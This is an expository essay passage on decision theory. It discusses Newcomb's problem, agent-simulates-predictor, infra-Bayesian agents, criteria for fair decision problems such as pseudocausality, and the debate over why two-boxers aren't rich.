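Kosoy has described how an agent might learn to be predictable in a repeated version of the game. In each round the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate its choice. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to simulate. Otherwise the predictor may, for example, assume two-boxing. The agent can then learn the hypothesis "if I run only programs the predictor can simulate and I take one box, the box will be full". This hypothesis guarantees a million dollars if the agent acts that way, and leaves open what happens if it doesn't. The agent could also learn a second hypothesis,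 which describes exactly how the prediction depends on the agent's state. But this hypothesis doesn't predict the state itself, so it guarantees only a thousand dollars. If the predictor can't be exploited, an agent that chooses by guaranteed payoff will converge to one-boxing.

Repetition helps less if the predictor only extrapolates from past rounds. An agent that cares little about the future will then take the extra thousand today, and Kosoy thinks it is right to, given what it values. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agent has no reason to one-box in that round, so it has none in the round before, and the same reasoning can remove the incentive from many earlier rounds. Another researcher, arguing with her, wanted the agent to one-box even in a single round against a predictor that has read its code. In his proposal, the agent spends the first part of its thinking time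 practising on small random problems of the same kind, and so may discover that deciding early sometimes helps. He concedes that if it discovers this too late, two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

Bargaining raises the same difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a superb predictor, so the person writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. If loss falls linearly from 1 for no money to 0 for 10 dollars, the person's loss is 0.1 and the agent's is 0.9.

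Committing first is riskier here than with the boxes. An agent that commits to writing 5 would do well against people who take this into account and write 5 too, but it would get nothing against somebody who writes 9 regardless. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* believes Drescher distilled his problem from this game.

### Agents that defy prediction

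Under policy $\pi_{12}$, the agent computes the prediction and does the opposite. It two-boxes if the prediction is one-boxing and one-boxes if the prediction is two-boxing, so no prediction of its action can be correct. A predictor that tried to simulate this agent step by step might never reach a prediction, because it would have to simulate the agent simulating the predictor, and so on.

The two transparent-box problems avoid this difficulty because their predictors predict only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. For $\pi_{12}$, the definite answer is that it would two-box. There is no stable prediction of what the agent will do when the agent responds to the prediction, so a complete statement of the problem needs a rule for agents that the predictor can't predict. The proof-searching predictor has such a rule, since it leaves the box empty when it finds no proof. An agent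 that follows $\pi_{12}$ then takes one empty box and has a loss of 1.

A carelessly built infra-Bayesian model would reward the agent for defying the predictor. Suppose the hidden state stores only a predicted action, the agent can compute it, and a mismatch leads to the zero contribution. Policy $\pi_{12}$ then contradicts both predictions, so every history contributes zero and the policy's worst-case loss is 0. Policy $\pi_{11}$ has a worst-case loss of 0.001, so the agent would choose $\pi_{12}$, expecting zero loss from a game that can't take place as described. Storing whole policies prevents this, because the opponent can always predict $\pi_{12}$ itself, and the modeller then has to specify what an agent with that policy finds in the box.

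Kosoy questioned the problem itself, because an agent with much more computing power than its predictor can defy the predictor by making sure that its prediction is wrong. She thinks it makes little sense to assume both that the agent is much stronger and that the predictor is likely to be right the first time. The reply was that an agent that can defy a predictor doesn't have to and has no particular motive to. This seems right about individual agents, since even a weak predictor can foresee what a very powerful agent will do if the agent settles on $\pi_{11}$ early. But Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor is accurate. If it learns this from meeting many such predictors, it will also learn a model in which one-boxing leads to a full box, and the puzzle disappears.

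Kosoy also pointed out that a perfect predictor requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. An agent whose hypotheses specify every probability can be deterministic without doing worse, because at least one of its best policies is always deterministic. An agent whose hypotheses leave some probabilities unspecified usually benefits from randomising. It could instead choose deterministically and treat any random source as part of the outside world, without assuming that the source is hidden from the predictor. If the predictor has access only to the agent's probabilities, as in the Death in Damascus problem, she thinks an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can still describe it, though the hypothesis would be fairly complex and hard to learn.

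However, being deterministic isn't enough to make a correct prediction possible. The agent that follows $\pi_{12}$ is deterministic, but no prediction of its action can be right as long as the agent can compute that prediction.

### When is a problem a fair test?

When an agent loses because it can calculate too much, the fault may lie with the agent or the problem. Some problems are plainly at fault, such as one in which a predictor punishes everyone except "alphabetical decision theorists", who presumably take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. No decision theory does best in every problem, because for any theory someone can invent a predictor that punishes its followers.

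Defenders of functional decision theory therefore claim only that it does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. They informally define a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who one-boxes, for whatever reason. It would be unfair if the predictor instead gave a million dollars to everyone who sincerely endorsed one-boxing, including those who misheard the instructions and took both boxes, because the reward would then depend on something other than behaviour.

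Taken literally, the criterion "depends only on the decisions made" excludes the transparent-boxes problem. With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, agents following $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ both take one box, but the first gets a million dollars and the second gets nothing, because the second would have taken both boxes if it had seen a full one. To include this problem, the criterion has to count decisions the agent would have made in other situations.

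The second criterion is therefore that payoffs may depend on the agent's whole policy but not on how the agent computes it. The map ν has this property by definition. Both transparent problems meet the criterion, but a predictor that rewards agents for having a particular name does not, since two agents with different names can have the same policy.

"Agent simulates predictor" seems to fail the requirement too. According to the question that opens the forum discussion, the predictor forecasts reliably only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. If one program arrived at $\pi_{11}$ by a short argument and another by a calculation too long for the predictor, they could find different amounts in the box despite following the same policy. One contributor had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory and reported that this problem fitted none of them.

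Another contributor to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* defended the problem as fair by imagining a long series of such games, where each predictor and agent know the results of all earlier games. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, such as what a program will output, and improves them as it finds patterns. It will eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the source code looks like, so only the policy matters in the long run. I think this defends the series well, but it doesn't help an agent in the first game, whose predictor has no record to learn from.

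Even payoffs that depend only on behaviour can be unfair. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. For other agents, this is an ordinary penalty on one action, which they can avoid by choosing another. The original agent can't avoid it, because the copy always makes the same choice. Defenders of functional decision theory suggest that an agent following a rival theory should face the corresponding game with a copy of itself, but they have no general way to translate an unfair problem for one theory into an equally unfair problem for another.

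A problem can also be unfair indirectly. For example, one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate only with blue-eyed agents, and a second player might cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with the first. The second player responds only to behaviour, but that behaviour occurs in an unfair game. Ruling out all responses to behaviour in other games would go too far, because a sensible player might want to know how its partner treats unconditional defectors. Under one proposal, a problem is fair if every other agent in it responds only to behaviour in fair problems. This definition is circular unless each agent may consider only agents simpler than itself, and the researcher who proposed it feared that this limit would exclude interesting cases.

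Pseudocausality, the third criterion, excludes problems in which a false prediction can hurt the agent without any chance of refutation.

| Problem | Only the decisions made matter | Only the policy matters | Pseudocausality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, closed box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, perfect predictor, empty-box rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, perfect predictor, full-box rule | No | Yes | No |
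| A predictor that rewards a name or a way of reasoning | No | No | Yes, for each agent separately |

The last row may look odd. Suppose a predictor fills the box only for agents whose names begin with A. An agent called Zeno finds the box empty under every policy, so it faces an ordinary environment in which it should take both boxes, and pseudocausality holds. No policy would earn Zeno more than a thousand dollars. The condition compares only the policies open to one agent, so it gives no basis for comparing Zeno's winnings with those of an agent called Alice. The same reasoning applies to a predictor that pays only causal decision theorists, as long as the agent can't change how it reasons. If it can, switching theories becomes one of its options.

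Some contributors doubted that a definition of fairness was worth having. One suggested that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, as the number game captures something about bargaining. He preferred to look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems people and AI systems will face. Others suspected that doing well against weak predictors means doing badly elsewhere. He replied that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits that problem.

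### Is pseudocausality a reasonable demand?

The step-by-step infra-Bayesian agent fails the full-box problem, which is a fair test under the second criterion but not under the third. Choosing the criterion that one's own theory satisfies is suspicious, so it matters whether there is an independent reason to choose it.

Kosoy's reason concerns how agents learn. Suppose an agent would two-box on seeing a full box, and believes that it faces a perfect predictor with the full-box rule. If this hypothesis is true, the agent never sees a full box, so seeing one shows that the hypothesis is false. A learner then has to discard the hypothesis, which was its reason to one-box, and act on its remaining hypotheses. Under those, the box may be full for reasons unconnected with the agent's choice, and then taking both boxes is better. Kosoy said that there is probably a literal impossibility theorem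 here, though she didn't offer one.

Kosoy's critic answered that he expected learning agents to learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. He didn't explain how, but an agent could do it by trying out whole policies and comparing their results, even against a perfect predictor that reads the policy the agent picks each time. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to be about agents that learn only from the results of their actions. Kosoy's argument is persuasive for those agents, but for learners in general it shows at most that success takes a great many trials, because the number of policies grows so quickly.

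She has also argued that no real agent is certain which problem it faces, so if it observes something that has probability zero in one problem, it should conclude that it is in a different one. On this view, problems that violate pseudocausality arise only because the predictor is assumed to be flawless. That is plausible, but a small error rate helps an agent only if it plays for long enough.

Kosoy later corrected her account, saying that pseudocausality is the right condition for the step-by-step theory but not for infra-Bayesian physicalism. She wrote that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box problem. It can still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated problems, and she gave two examples.

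In the first example, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem with a closed box. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed, and the agent isn't allowed to randomise. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist agent that presses A may not regard the version that pressed B as itself, and so may believe the predictor can't foresee what that version does. If that version might two-box, one-boxing doesn't guarantee that the box is full, so the agent may take both. This follows from the rule that lets physicalist agents disregard false memories.

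The second example adds a light that is always red. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green, sees red, takes both boxes and leaves with \$1,001,000. A physicalist agent that remembered a green light would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, so it might two-box after green as well. If it did, it would find the box empty. This example differs from the full-box problem, where a one-boxer does see a full box, because no policy here leads to a green light.

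These examples show roughly where the boundary lies, but Kosoy didn't state an exact criterion to replace pseudocausality.

All these comparisons treat the updateless choice as correct, which is a problem for Kosoy because she thinks functional decision theory is not well defined. She has therefore proposed a different test, which gives the agent an early chance to bind itself and checks whether its own theory ever requires it to do so. Causal decision theory requires this in Newcomb's problem, and evidential decision theory requires it in the termite problem. Kosoy states that a limiting form of the infra-Bayesian rule never requires it in problems that satisfy a version of pseudocausality. The limiting form adds an ever larger constant to every loss, which makes contradictions ever more attractive by comparison. Like infinite reward in Nirvana, it changes abruptly in response to tiny probabilities,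 and she doubts that a learning agent could use it.

### Why aren't causal decision theorists rich?

Newcomb's problem with a closed box meets all three criteria, so defenders of one-boxing think it fair to compare winnings. One-boxers leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. The defenders ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is the rational choice. This challenge is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of David Lewis's 1981 reply.

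Lewis, who defended two-boxing, answered that the predictor had arranged in advance to reward irrational choices, so the winners' wealth is no evidence that they chose well. In 1999, James Joyce developed this reply by comparing the options each agent had. The one-boxer could have taken \$1,001,000 but took \$1,000,000, while the two-boxer could get only \$1,000 or nothing and took the \$1,000. She may envy the one-boxer's options, but she chose the better of her own, since taking only the closed box would have left her with nothing.

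This reply would be entirely convincing if the predictor chose whom to pay by their names. Zeno never had a chance at the million, so nobody would tell Zeno to choose differently. Defenders of functional decision theory deny that two-boxers are in Zeno's position. The payment depends on the predicted choice, not on whether the agent is rational, and a causal decision theorist who predictably one-boxed, even by mistake, would get the million.

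They also object to the way Joyce counts opportunities. Describing the two-boxer's options as nothing or \$1,000 holds the prediction fixed while her choice varies. If the options are policies, both players had the same ones, worth \$1,000,000 and \$1,000, and the two-boxer took the worse. Each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of one option being better in all cases. An evidential decision theorist can even count giving up smoking as the better option in the smoking lesion problem. So two-boxing being better for each fixed prediction isn't neutral evidence for causal decision theory. A causal theorist can answer that the comparison of winnings isn't neutral either, because it groups people by policy and so assumes that they were choosing a policy.

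The argument from wealth doesn't support evidential decision theory in general. Agents who follow the theory get rich from Newcomb's predictor, but they also pay the termite blackmailer, which leaves them \$990 poorer on average than agents who refuse. Not everyone finds large winnings decisive, either. One writer who is drawn to both answers finds two-boxing more tempting if the predictor is his long-dead great-grandfather, who was right only 80% of the time. One-boxers would still average \$800,000 and two-boxers \$201,000, but it is harder to believe that today's choice has any bearing on what the great-grandfather put in a box before he died.

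Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The program may rewrite itself before the copying, and each program may rewrite itself afterwards. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends a rewrite that guarantees cooperation, because the copy will inherit it and the program's loss will be 1/3 instead of 2/3. If the program is copied without making that rewrite, the theory then recommends against it, because neither program can now cause the other to change. A causal decision theorist therefore has to hold that the copying ends the chance of mutual cooperation, even though the two programs still run the same code and will make the same decision about the rewrite.
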